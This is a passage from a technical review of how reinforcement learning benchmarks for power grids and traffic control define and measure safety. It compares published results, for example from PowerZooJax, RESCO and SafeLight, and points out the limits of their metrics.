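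The reward subtracts energy lost in the batteries, energy lost in the lines and a charge for trading with the main grid. The local grid sells energy at half the price it pays, so the charge is a quarter of the purchase price for each unit bought or sold. The benchmark therefore penalizes an imbalance through the reward and never counts it as a violation.

EnEnv has no separate safety cost either. Bogucki and colleagues write that the power flow calculation satisfies the voltage and line limits they list, but the standard calculation they name, Newton–Raphson, only solves the balance equations. It can show a high voltage or an overloaded line but doesn't prevent it. EnEnv as published therefore tests efficiency, and a researcher who wanted to test safety would have to add costs for these limits.

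Even the efficiency task proved hard. A controller that leaves the batteries idle matches the score of a grid without them, yet many methods did no better, and some did worse. On the 200-bus grid, only SAC and a version with an independent SAC learner for each battery clearly beat the idle score, by about 10% and 9%. Bogucki and colleagues suggest that exploration lowers scores here because charging and discharging at random wastes energy. They also tested each learner on the same year of data every 25 training episodes and reported its best result. This selection favours the learners, yet many still failed to beat idle batteries.

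### Safety filters and forecasts in CommonPower

Whether a battery controller's action is safe often depends on what happens next. Suppose a building has a 10 kWh charge in its battery, which has to cover its demand for the coming hour. If the demand forecast is 6 ± 1 kWh, a safety filter has to keep 7 kWh in reserve, and the policy may sell 3 kWh. If the margin of error grows to 3 kWh, the filter has to keep 9 kWh, leaving only 1 kWh to sell. The same policy therefore earns less with the poorer forecast.

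*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) presents a Python tool for studying this interaction. Users assemble a grid from components such as batteries, electric vehicles and gas turbines, and the tool combines the components' equations into one model. From that model it automatically derives a safety filter and a baseline model predictive controller. Researchers usually build such filters by hand for each case, so an automatic one makes it easier to compare learners under the same protection. Users can also train and exchange forecasting models and choose how the filter's corrections affect the learner's reward. According to the paper, the safety mechanisms in earlier tools were fixed in the code and couldn't pass corrections back to the learner.

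CommonPower balances power in two stages. Groups of buildings first choose their own actions without considering the power lines between them. The grid operator then adjusts equipment such as a gas turbine to keep power flows within their limits. The user decides how the groups share the cost of this adjustment.

The filter's guarantee holds only if the true demand and weather stay within the forecaster's stated error bounds and the model covers everything the real equipment can do. To save computing time, the tool enforces the power flow limits only for the forecast conditions, not for the whole range of possible errors. A filtered controller could therefore keep every battery within its limits and still overload a line on a day when demand differs from the forecast.

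### PowerZooJax's five tasks

PowerZooJax covers more of the power system than these benchmarks. The table summarises the tasks that Pan and colleagues define and the separate safety costs of each. Every episode lasts one day, divided into half-hour steps for the first four tasks and five-minute steps for the data-centre task.

| Task | Controllers | Reward | Safety costs | Test days per seed | Stress splits |
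|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market bidding, 5 buses | 5 competing companies | Each company's profit | Line overload | 30 | Higher demand; less wind |
| Transmission, 118 buses | 1, for 54 generators | Negative operating cost | Line overload; reserve shortfall | 50 | Higher demand; lower line limits |
| Distribution, 33 buses | 1, for 6 flexible loads | Negative network loss | Buses outside the voltage band | 50 | None |
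| Local devices, 141 buses | 12, for batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads | Negative network loss | Voltage; line overload; device cost | 30 | Higher demand; more solar; narrower voltage band |
| Data-centre microgrid | 1 | Negative energy use, cost and emissions | Unfinished jobs; overheating; power shortfall | 10 | Several, including harder cooling and less renewable power |

Pan and colleagues train each learner with five random seeds and test it on days held out from training. They also test it on stress splits, which are test sets with harsher conditions. For the transmission task, one stress split raises demand by 15% and the other lowers every line's limit to 85% of its normal value. They do not retrain the learners for these conditions, so the splits measure how much safety margin a policy has left.

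The tasks balance supply and demand in different ways. In the transmission task, an optimisation inside the environment makes generation match demand exactly. On the distribution grids, the substation supplies whatever the local devices don't. In the data centre, a diesel generator covers as much of the remainder as it can, and any shortfall counts as a safety cost, the only one in the suite that directly measures unmet demand.

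### The transmission result

The transmission task is a unit commitment problem. SafeOR-Gym, a suite of operations research tasks, also includes this type of problem. Every half-hour, the policy outputs two numbers for each of the 54 generators. It uses the sign of the first to request that the generator be on or off. The environment overrides this request, a form of action repair, if the generator hasn't been in its current state for the minimum time. The second number indicates the policy's preferred output for the generator, which the optimisation follows as far as the limits allow. The policy also receives a perfect forecast of total demand for the next two hours.

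Pan and colleagues compared PPO, trained on operating cost alone, with a Lagrangian version and two simple rules. The merit-order rule switches on the cheapest generators until their capacity exceeds demand by 5%, regardless of line limits. The all-on rule keeps every generator running.

| Controller | Cost per day | Reserve shortfall | Overload | Overload, lower line limits | Overload, higher demand |
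|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58M | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit order | £2.89M | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50M | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All on | £4.34M | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

According to the appendix, these percentages are rates per step, although the main text gives PPO's rates "over all evaluations", which sounds like a share of test days. PPO's 35.5% therefore corresponds to about 17 overloaded half-hours a day, and the Lagrangian version's 5.9% to just under three. The share of days with at least one overload could be much higher, since even a 5.9% rate is compatible with an overload every day.

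The Lagrangian version costs 2.2 times as much as PPO. It costs 19% less than the all-on rule, but it has more overloads in all three test conditions and a thinner safety margin. When the line limits fall, its overload rate rises by nearly 10 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the all-on rule. An operator who cared mainly about safety would choose the all-on rule, which involves no learning.

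None of the four controllers meets the benchmark's standard of zero violations of both types at every step. The reserve requirement is easier to meet than the line limits, because a controller can satisfy it by switching on more generators anywhere on the grid. Relieving an overloaded line requires running the right generators in the right places.

The frequency of overloads alone also understates how much the Lagrangian version improved on PPO. Pan and colleagues measure total overload by adding up the megawatts above each line's limit, and they report a daily average of 247.67 for PPO and 1.76 for the Lagrangian version. Dividing by the number of overloaded half-hours gives about 14.5 MW for PPO and 0.6 MW for the Lagrangian version. Overloads therefore occurred about one-sixth as often with the Lagrangian version and were less than one-twentieth as large.

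PPO's overload costs vary widely from day to day, and a few days evidently dominate its average. Pan and colleagues write that the worst tenth of its episodes have overload costs more than ten times the mean. That can't be true of every day in that tenth, because their combined costs would exceed the total for all days.

Some of the remaining small overloads may be numerical errors. The optimisation inside the environment already includes the line limits, so an overload should arise only if the running generators can't meet demand within those limits, or if the solver stops before it satisfies them exactly. The solver runs for a fixed 200 iterations, keeping the power balance exact and approaching the other limits gradually. Even the all-on rule, which makes every generator available, has overloads in 3.5% of steps. Counting only overloads above 1 MW would show how many matter physically.

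The ordinary test days also come from a different time of year than the training days. The training data run from April to December 2025 and the test data from January to March 2026. Each controller's 250 test days come from a 90-day period, so many of them must overlap.

### Where reward and safety hardly conflict

Cost and safety clearly conflict in the transmission task, because PPO became less safe as its costs fell during training. The other four tasks are weaker tests of safe RL, at least under ordinary conditions.

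On the 33-bus distribution grid, plain PPO had both the lowest network loss and the fewest voltage violations of all six controllers, contrary to what Pan and colleagues expected. They had predicted that the reward and the voltage limit would conflict.

| Controller | Network loss per day (MWh) | Buses outside the band per step |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.94 | 0.0003 |
| Sauté PPO | 1.94 | 0.0029 |
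| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.41 | 0.0173 |
| No control | 2.89 | 0.2067 |

The Lagrangian version lost more energy than PPO and had about fifty times as many violations. Pan and colleagues explain that violations became so rare during training that the safety cost carried little information, and the learner ended up with an overcautious policy.

PPO could do well on both measures because neither the reward nor the safety cost penalizes cutting customers' demand. The controller can postpone demand or cut it altogether, and lower demand reduces losses and raises voltages that would otherwise be too low. PPO cut roughly 17 MWh of demand a day and reduced losses by about 1 MWh, a trade no grid operator would make. Penalizing undelivered energy would create the conflict between the two measures that the task now lacks.

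On the 141-bus grid, voltage stayed within the permitted band on ordinary days even without control, so the main safety cost couldn't distinguish the methods. Voltage never rose above its nominal value, even in the stress split that doubles the solar capacity. The task therefore doesn't test the high midday voltages that make solar power difficult for distribution grids. The methods differed only when Pan and colleagues narrowed the band from 0.94–1.06 to 0.96–1.04. Without control, voltage then left the band in 8.7 of the day's 48 steps. A simple droop rule reduced this to 6.0, and IPPO, in which each device learns from its own observations, reduced it to 4.9. The Lagrangian version of IPPO reduced it only to 7.9.

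IPPO's reward already includes a fixed penalty for voltage violations, so it isn't a purely reward-driven baseline here. The Lagrangian version may also have done worse because it applies a single adaptive weight to all three safety costs. One of these, the device cost, includes solar energy curtailed by an inverter, which is lost income rather than a danger. Avoiding that loss could have made the learner less likely to act at all.

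The data-centre controller schedules computing jobs, cooling, a battery and a diesel generator. On ordinary days, none of the tested controllers let the servers overheat or ran short of power, including one that does no scheduling. Unfinished jobs were extremely rare. SAC earned a better return than PPO (−2,595 compared with −2,845). Both trained with fixed penalties, so the experiment doesn't include a constrained method. Pan and colleagues define stress splits for this task, such as one with reduced backup generation, but publish results only for ordinary days.

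In the market task, line overloads are only a diagnostic and don't constrain the learner. The return is the generating companies' profit, which grows when they raise prices, so a higher score is bad for their customers. Companies that bid their true costs earn about £7,000 a day between them, the IPPO learners earn £395,000, and companies that always bid the maximum earn £598,000.

### Why a faster simulator matters for evaluation

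Most grid benchmarks calculate power flow on the central processor (CPU) and run the neural network on a graphics processor (GPU), so the two have to exchange data at every step. Pan and colleagues rewrote the grid calculations to run the whole training loop on the GPU, which can simulate thousands of days in parallel.

The speedup depends on how much of the work was grid calculation. Training on the 141-bus task took 79 seconds, compared with about 17 hours with a CPU simulator. In the data-centre task, where the physics is simple arithmetic, the time fell from about four minutes to 33 seconds. For the transmission task, Pan and colleagues report 515 seconds on the GPU and a 21-fold speedup. However, the two CPU versions ran for 10,799 and 10,801 seconds, almost exactly three hours, although one simulates steps about four times as fast as the other. A three-hour time limit would explain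 this and would mean that the true speedup is larger.

A fast simulator lets researchers run many more seeds, test rare conditions and tune every method equally well. Five seeds on the 141-bus task take less than seven minutes on the GPU and more than three days with the slower CPU version. As Pan and colleagues note, the baselines of the transmission benchmark MARL2Grid-TR needed roughly 120,000 CPU hours, which makes them hard for anyone else to repeat. PowerZooJax's own experiments don't yet take much advantage of its GPU speed, since they still use five seeds.

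The suite is fast, but its transmission task uses a linear approximation of power flow that leaves out voltage, and its largest grid has 141 buses. Pan and colleagues list the limited grid size and simplified treatment of uncertainty among the suite's weaknesses, and warn that a strong score doesn't guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

### Limits, service, comfort and cost

Benchmarks for buildings and vehicle charging report many indicators, but only some measure safety. In CityLearn, the best-known building benchmark, controllers operate batteries and other flexible equipment across a neighbourhood. The environment in *CityLearn* (2020) has a function named "cost" that summarises the neighbourhood's electricity use, for example as the average daily peak. This is the objective the controller should minimise, not a safety cost, so a researcher who used it as a constraint in a Lagrangian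 method would be limiting the objective itself.

Later versions broadened the benchmark. *CityLearn v2* (2024) supports one controller for all buildings, an independent controller for each building, or separate controllers that share information. *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (Nweye and Nagy, 2024) demonstrates it on 17 control problems of varying complexity. *CityLearn v3* (2026) adds indicators for undelivered energy and for equipment that started late, and it exports the full course of each run so that users can see why an indicator changed.

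SustainGym, a 2023 collection of tasks, covers five energy management uses, including electric vehicle charging and data centres, as Eichelbeck and colleagues note. *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) uses the simulator EV2Gym, which reports the usual mixture of measures for vehicle charging: energy delivered, peak transformer load, number of overloads and user satisfaction.

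The table sorts indicators from these benchmarks by what they measure.

| Indicator | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Line or transformer overload | PowerZooJax, EV2Gym | Safety limit |
| Voltage outside the band | PowerZooJax | Safety limit |
| Reserve shortfall | PowerZooJax | Safety margin |
| Server overheating, power shortfall | PowerZooJax | Safety limit |
| Undelivered energy, late starts | *CityLearn v3* | Service |
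| Unfinished computing jobs | PowerZooJax | Service |
| User satisfaction | EV2Gym | Service |
| Indoor temperature | *CityLearn v3* | Comfort |
| Peak demand, rate of change of demand | *CityLearn v3* | Strain on the grid, without a fixed limit |
| Energy cost, emissions, unused solar power | *CityLearn v3*, PowerZooJax | Cost |

The boundary between inconvenience and danger depends on the setting. A warm office is uncomfortable, but a hospital ward without cooling in a heatwave is dangerous. Undelivered energy is a minor inconvenience if a car charges an hour late, but an emergency if the load is medical equipment. A benchmark can treat any of these as a constraint if it states the limit.

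*EVLearn* (2024), which adds electric vehicles to CityLearn, follows the common practice of dividing each indicator by its value without control. A peak-demand score of 0.9 therefore means a 10% reduction. Suppose a transformer is rated at 100 kW. If the uncontrolled peak was 120 kW, the controlled peak is 108 kW, which still overloads the transformer. The score would be the same for an uncontrolled peak of 80 kW, which would not have overloaded the transformer even without control. The score can therefore rank controllers by how much they reduce the peak, but it doesn't show whether a controller is safe.

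Counting safety violations can also mislead if nobody measures service. A charging controller can avoid every overload by leaving the cars uncharged. An overload count would rate it as perfectly safe, and the failure would show only in the energy delivered. PPO did something similar on PowerZooJax's distribution grid, where it reduced losses and voltage violations by cutting customers' demand.

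## Benchmarks for traffic signals and vehicles in traffic

A traffic signal controls which streams of traffic may enter a junction and for how long. RL researchers have mostly trained signal controllers to reduce delay. The main safety limit is that streams with crossing paths must not have the right of way at the same time, and most signal benchmarks build this limit into the environment, so no controller can break it. A self-driving vehicle has no comparable list of safe actions, so studies of merging and busy intersections must measure collisions or collision risk directly.

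### Phases and clearance times

A phase is a combination of green lights that a signal can show at the same time. At a crossroads, one phase might let traffic from the north and south go while everyone else waits. To change phase, the signal shows yellow and then red to the moving traffic, and often keeps every light red for a moment before the next green. A phase may have a minimum green time, for example to let pedestrians finish crossing.

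The right lengths for the yellow and all-red periods depend on traffic speed and the size of the junction. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs 46 metres to stop. Anyone closer than that when the light turns yellow has to continue, and may need up to 3.3 seconds to reach the stop line. If yellow lasts only 3 seconds, drivers between 42 and 46 metres away can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before red. Signals then hold all lights at red because a car that crosses the line at the last moment needs another 1.8 seconds to clear a junction 20 metres wide.

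### How a simulator moves vehicles

Most signal benchmarks run on SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source simulator that moves every vehicle individually, typically in steps of one second. A car-following model sets each vehicle's speed from the distance to the vehicle in front. SUMO's default model picks a speed $v$ from which the driver could still stop in time if the vehicle in front braked hard. In simplified form:

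$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}\ \le\ g+\frac{v_f^2}{2b}$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the vehicles, $v_f$ the speed of the one in front, $\tau$ the driver's reaction time and $b$ the braking rate. If a queue stands 40 metres ahead, $\tau$ is 1 second and $b$ is 4.5 m/s², the highest permitted speed is 15 m/s, because the car travels 15 metres before the driver reacts and 25 metres while braking. As the gap shrinks, so does the permitted speed, and the car comes to rest behind the queue. SUMO also slows drivers at random to imitate imperfect driving. At junctions, vehicles normally give way to those with priority.

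### RESCO

By 2021, developers of several learned signal controllers had each claimed the best performance, but they had tested on different, often custom-made road networks. Ault and Sharon, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, introduced RESCO to compare the controllers on equal terms. Its six tasks come from existing SUMO models of two German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt, with real road layouts and calibrated demand. In each city, one task covers a single junction, another a series of junctions along a main road, and a third a congested district.

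Every ten seconds, the controller picks a phase for each junction from a fixed list. If the phase changes, the environment shows yellow for the first three seconds. Users can build the reward from travel time, delay, waiting time, queue length or pressure, which is the difference between the queues entering and leaving a junction.

Ault and Sharon compared four learned controllers. IDQN and IPPO both train a separate learner for each junction, IDQN with deep Q-learning and IPPO with PPO. MPLight uses one network for all junctions and rewards low pressure. FMA2C adds managers that coordinate groups of junctions. The table gives the average delay in seconds during each run's best training episode, averaged over five seeds.

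| Task | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, main road | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, district | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, one junction | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, main road | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, district | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

IPPO comes first on four of the six tasks only because the table uses the best episode. Over the last ten episodes of training, IDQN was ahead on every task except the Cologne district. MPLight's 78-second delay in the Ingolstadt district comes from episode 64, after which its training diverged and the delay rose above 200 seconds.

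Results on the regular grids used in earlier papers did not reliably predict results on these city tasks. When Ault and Sharon recreated the 16-junction grid from the original FMA2C paper, FMA2C beat IDQN by 44%, although the two algorithms may have had different sensor data in that test. IDQN had lower delay than FMA2C on all six city tasks. Ault and Sharon suggest that MPLight performs poorly because it shares one set of parameters among junctions with very different layouts.

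### LibSignal and the choice of simulator

*Libsignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such results depend on the simulator. The library runs ten controllers, seven of them learned, on nine data sets in both SUMO and CityFlow. CityFlow, which its developers optimised for RL, is simpler than SUMO. Its signals have only red and green, and its vehicles rarely change lanes and don't slow down at random.

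CityFlow and SUMO agreed roughly only after careful calibration. Before calibration, fixed signal timings on a 16-junction network from Hangzhou gave an average travel time of 689 seconds in CityFlow and 301 seconds in SUMO. After calibration, the times were 628 and 573 seconds. The next table gives average travel times, in seconds, for the single junction in Cologne after calibration. MaxPressure is a simple rule, with no learning, that gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

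| Controller | CityFlow | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| IDQN | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| PressLight | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| FRAP | 59.5 | 75.3 |
| MPLight | 60.3 | 85.3 |
| MaxPressure | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| MAPG | 73.6 | 85.1 |
| Fixed timings, 30 seconds | 166.9 | 176.1 |

MaxPressure, a traditional method, ranked sixth in CityFlow and first in SUMO, which contradicts Mei and colleagues' conclusions that rankings are generally consistent and that methods based on Q-learning always outperform traditional ones. Rankings were more stable on a synthetic 16-junction grid, where MPLight, FRAP and IDQN were the top three in both simulators.

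Results also changed between versions of the same study. The *LibSignal* preprint (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) reported a travel time of 1,134 seconds for IPPO at the Cologne junction in SUMO, while the journal version reported 58 seconds. Training stopped after 200 iterations in both versions, which Mei and colleagues acknowledge is early for IPPO.

LibSignal reports travel time, queue length, throughput (the number of vehicles that complete their trips) and two forms of delay. One compares each vehicle's actual travel time with its expected time. The other estimates delay from current speeds, as RESCO does, and sometimes conflicts with the other measures, so Mei and colleagues recommend always reporting travel time.

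Average travel time can also be misleading. On another single-junction task in SUMO, the learned controller MAPG had an average travel time of 118 seconds, 4% longer than MaxPressure's 113. But only 1,413 vehicles completed their trips in the simulated hour, compared with 1,966 under MaxPressure. The average probably undercounts the waiting time of vehicles that, when the hour ended, were still stuck in traffic or hadn't yet entered the network.

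*T-REX* (2025) adds traffic incidents to this kind of test and measures how well learned signal controllers keep traffic moving afterwards. The incidents are part of the scenario, like heavy demand, so the benchmark does not measure whether a controller's own decisions make crashes more likely.

### Why safety goes unscored

Neither RESCO nor LibSignal scores controllers on safety. Both restrict the controller to a list of phases already judged acceptable for the junction, and RESCO's environment inserts the yellow light automatically. Even a controller that picks phases at random can't give green at the same time to two streams that the list keeps apart. A measure of such conflicts would therefore be zero for every method.

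This is sensible, since a learner shouldn't need to discover by trial and error that crossing streams shouldn't move together. But the list doesn't remove every danger that depends on the controller. Some phases let drivers turn across oncoming traffic. Every phase change also forces approaching drivers to decide whether to brake, so a controller that switches more often creates more of these decisions. RESCO uses three seconds of yellow by default at all junctions, but the safe length depends on approach speed.

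### SafeLight's collision count

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studies left turns across oncoming traffic. These turns are protected when oncoming vehicles have a red light, and permitted when both streams have green and the turning driver must wait for a gap. Permitted turns reduce delay but are more dangerous.

SUMO's drivers normally give way, so Du and colleagues imitated aggressive driving by raising the probability that a driver ignores conflicting vehicles already in the junction. They then counted collisions. Their safety model applies rules from a US government manual on signal timing. One rule treats a permitted left turn as unsafe if more than 15% of oncoming drivers exceed 45 miles per hour.

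Du and colleagues used these rules in several ways. SafeLight-Act is a safety filter that turns the left-turn light red when a permitted turn is unsafe under the rules. SafeLight-R changes the reward to discourage the learner from preferring unsafe actions, and SafeLight-Loss adds a similar penalty to the function that training minimises. The table gives results for a synthetic junction, averaged over ten runs. The weighted-reward method adds a safety term to the reward.

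| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| RL without safety rules | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight-Loss | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight-Act | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight-R | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Weighted reward | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Fixed timings | 27.4 | 7.0 |

The learner without safety rules reduced delay by 61% compared with fixed timings but had 3.5 times as many collisions. A benchmark that measured only delay would rank it first. The three SafeLight versions in this test build on IPPO, while the learner without safety rules uses a form of deep Q-learning, so part of the difference between it and SafeLight may come from the algorithm.

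The results are also too sparse to rank the two safest versions. SafeLight-Act averaged 0.2 collisions per run, or two in ten runs, and SafeLight-R had none. In a separate test where all versions used deep Q-learning, SafeLight-Act reduced collisions by 94% on the synthetic junction and by 86% on a real junction layout from Cologne.

Du and colleagues replayed the collisions that SafeLight-Act failed to prevent, and all of them involved a yellow light. In one, a car turned left on green while an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the junction when the light turned red, and an opposing vehicle hit it. The filter's rules cover left turns but not the length of the yellow and all-red periods, so it couldn't prevent either collision.

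Collisions were also more frequent when the controller could choose phases in any order than when it followed a fixed cycle and adjusted only the timings. RESCO and LibSignal let their learned controllers choose the order freely, so they measure delay under the form of control that appears more dangerous.

### Action masks and Petri nets

Other researchers prevent unsafe phase changes before the learner can choose them. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, used a SUMO model of a junction in the German town of Lemgo. The signal has eight phases, and a graph shows which phase may follow which, and when. For instance, the signal must show red to everyone for more than six seconds before green switches from the east–west road to the north–south road. A phase in which pedestrians cross must last at least ten seconds.

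At each step, an action mask determines which phases may come next from the graph, the current phase and the time already spent in it. It sets the probability of every other phase to zero, so the learner chooses only among the allowed phases. A safety filter instead corrects a choice after the learner has made it.

Müller and Sabatelli trained PPO five times with a mask and five times with a filter. Two of the five filtered learners got stuck in poor policies, with average queues of about 75 metres, while all five masked learners kept queues between 50 and 54 metres. The published averages hide most of this difference because they use only the best three runs of each method. Over those runs, the average return is −707 with the mask and −749 with the filter, compared with −721 and −963 over all five. Pedestrians waited longer with the mask, at 18.7 seconds compared with 14.1 with the filter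 in the best three runs.

A second mask forbids behaviour that might annoy drivers, such as turning a light red and then giving green to the same stream again. The learners that used both masks performed more consistently but had slightly lower returns.

The experiment doesn't count collisions, because Müller and Sabatelli treat any policy that obeys the graph as safe. Yet some phases give green to vehicles from opposite directions, including those turning left, and permitted turns like these caused collisions in SafeLight.

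*Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig, 2024) expresses the rules as a Petri net instead. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that move the tokens between places. A transition can happen only if each place that feeds it holds enough tokens. In the paper's junction, all directions share one safety token. Turning a pair of lanes green takes the token, and turning the pair red puts it back, so a second pair can't turn green until the first is red. Engineers can prove such properties of the net before training.

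The learner is a version of DQN that considers only permitted actions, both when it acts and when it estimates future reward. Sachweh and colleagues ran the two best versions of this learner and of ordinary DQN 200 times each.

| Controller | Forbidden choices | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with Petri net | 0% and 0% | 6.6 and 6.9 |
| Ordinary DQN | 35% and 39% | 7.2 and 7.6 |
| Fixed sequences | 0% and 0% | 17.2 and 24.5 |

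The zero for the constrained learner follows from its design, so it only confirms that the code works. The 35% and 39% don't measure danger, because a wrapper replaced each forbidden choice with a neutral action before it reached the junction. The reward for these DQN learners didn't penalize forbidden choices, so ordinary DQN had no incentive to avoid them and could even use them as another way of doing nothing. The junction is a simple simulation that Sachweh and colleagues wrote, and its Petri net has no yellow light or clearance time. A policy could therefore always obey the net and still cause the yellow-light collisions that Du and colleagues observed.

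### What a simulated collision can mean

In SUMO, a controller's collision count depends heavily on the driver model. Default drivers give way at junctions and drive slowly enough to stop in time, so an absence of collisions is weak evidence that a signal is safe. Du and colleagues had to make drivers break these rules to get any collisions, and the count depends on how often drivers broke them. The ratio of two controllers' counts is more informative than either count, but only if it stays about the same when drivers break the rules more or less often. Testing several probabilities of rule-breaking would show whether it does.

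The modified drivers also make only one kind of mistake, which is to ignore vehicles inside the junction. As far as the published description goes, they still keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, so the count would not include rear-end collisions, which can happen when one driver brakes for a yellow light and the next expects to drive through. A controller that changes phase more often would create more of these situations without scoring worse.

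Traffic engineers also use surrogate safety measures, which record near misses instead of crashes. The best known is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed:

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{g}{v-v_f}\qquad\text{if } v>v_f$$

A car travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind another travelling at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. A benchmark could return a safety cost at every step where this time is below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds. For crossing paths, the equivalent measure is post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a point and another reaching it. Near misses are far more frequent than crashes, so a test that counts them needs fewer simulated hours to distinguish two controllers. Du and colleagues preferred collisions because they are a more direct sign of danger than hard braking or a predicted risk score.

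Surrogate measures can also miss dangers. For example, time to collision is undefined when one car follows two metres behind another at the same speed, although the second driver couldn't react in time if the first braked.

They also inherit the assumptions of the car-following model. Under SUMO's rule, a car that approaches a stationary queue as fast as the model permits has a gap of $v\tau+v^2/2b$. Dividing by its speed gives

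$$\text{TTC}=\tau+\frac{v}{2b}.$$

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 4.5 m/s², the time to collision is 2.7 seconds at 15 m/s and falls below 1.5 seconds only when the car is slower than 4.5 m/s, about 16 km/h. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the benchmark would count only slow, harmless approaches as near misses. To produce realistic near misses, the simulator must include drivers who sometimes misjudge distance or react late.

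### Merging into dense traffic

Collisions are easier to interpret when a learned policy controls a vehicle, because its decisions can cause them directly. Researchers use simulators such as highway-env, a lightweight model of motorway driving; MetaDrive, which generates road layouts; and CARLA, which models urban traffic in more detail. MetaDrive's safe-driving tasks return a cost for crashes separately from the reward. But many studies still penalize collisions through the reward, and those that use a separate cost often define their own.

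*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses highway-env to simulate a car that starts on a ramp and has to join the motorway within a 70-metre merging zone. Twice a second, the policy chooses to accelerate, slow down, change lane left or right, or carry on as before. A lower-level controller turns the choice into steering and acceleration.

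The safety cost adds up collisions, risky situations and unnecessary manoeuvres. A situation counts as risky if, for example, another vehicle is in the target lane within 5 metres and travelling at nearly the same speed. The time-to-collision measure does not detect this case. The reward also has a safety term, so the same danger can count twice.

A Lagrangian version of SAC learns to keep the total cost under a limit. A safety filter then predicts where the chosen action would take the car over the next five steps and replaces the action if a collision is likely. The lattice planner generates many possible paths and picks the best, without any learning. Li and colleagues trained every learner in medium traffic and tested it on 400 merges at each of three traffic densities. The next table gives approximate numbers of collisions, calculated from their rounded collision rates.

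| Method | High density | Medium | Low | Total in 1,200 merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Lagrangian SAC without filter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Lagrangian SAC with filter | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| SAC | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Dueling DQN | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| PPO | 1 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Lattice planner | 5 | 4 | 11 | 20 |

The study's text gives the full method's collision rate in medium traffic as 0.05, or 2 collisions in 400 runs. But 2 collisions in 400 runs is a rate of 0.005, which matches the study's results table.

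Li and colleagues' method ties on collisions with PPO in dense traffic, with dueling DQN in medium traffic and with both SAC and dueling DQN in light traffic, although they write that it always has fewer collisions than the baselines. The overall difference between 5 collisions and 9 could easily be due to chance. Only the lattice planner clearly has more collisions, though it merged about a second faster.

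The filter had no visible effect on collisions. Lagrangian SAC had 5 without it and 8 with it, and the full method, which adds the filter and a longer look ahead in learning, also had 5. The filter did reduce the average safety cost in dense traffic, from 0.23 to 0.02. But this cost includes predicted collisions and unnecessary lane changes, which are among the actions the filter blocks, so the reduction mainly shows that the filter followed its rules.

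The method also lets the user choose how cautious the car should be. Rules combine the user's preference with the traffic density to set the cost limit, which ranges from 0 to 0.1 and is higher for an aggressive driver. Li and colleagues trained the car with four limits, and a limit of 0.01 gave the lowest cost and the highest reward. Higher limits increased the cost with little change in reward, so choosing aggressive driving in this task would add risk for almost no benefit.

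### Intersections with several kinds of road user

At a busy intersection, avoiding one danger can make another worse. If a cyclist cuts in ahead of the car while another vehicle follows closely behind, braking protects the cyclist but raises the risk of a rear-end collision. With a single safety cost, the learner receives only the sum of the two effects.

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, therefore give each type of danger its own cost and limit. Their method changes the policy in the direction

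$$\nabla J-\sum_k w_k\,\lambda_k\,\nabla J_{c,k}$$

where $\nabla J$ is the change to the policy that most increases the return, and $\nabla J_{c,k}$ is the change that most increases cost $k$. Each cost has a Lagrangian weight $\lambda_k$. A standard Lagrangian method sets every $w_k$ to 1. If harder braking lowers one weighted cost by 3 and raises another by 2, the two effects nearly cancel and the policy hardly changes. In tests with a Lagrangian version of PPO, Lian and colleagues found that some pairs of costs frequently pulled the policy in opposite directions.

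To fix this, they adjust $w_k$ for each situation during training, based on how hard a limit has been to satisfy so far and how serious the present risk is. More urgent dangers therefore get more weight. A Lagrangian weight alone can't adapt to each situation because it changes only gradually over many episodes.

Lian and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with pedestrians, two-wheelers and other vehicles, some of which behave adversarially. They report fewer collisions than with existing methods and no loss of traffic efficiency. The method uses the new weighting only during training. After that, the car follows the trained policy alone, and no filter checks its actions before it carries them out.

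## How scores are combined into rankings

Testing a learned controller produces a return and a safety cost for each episode. To rank controllers, researchers summarize these results in a few numbers, then decide how much extra safety cost a higher return can justify. Either step can change which controller ranks first, even with the same test results.

### Summarising many episodes

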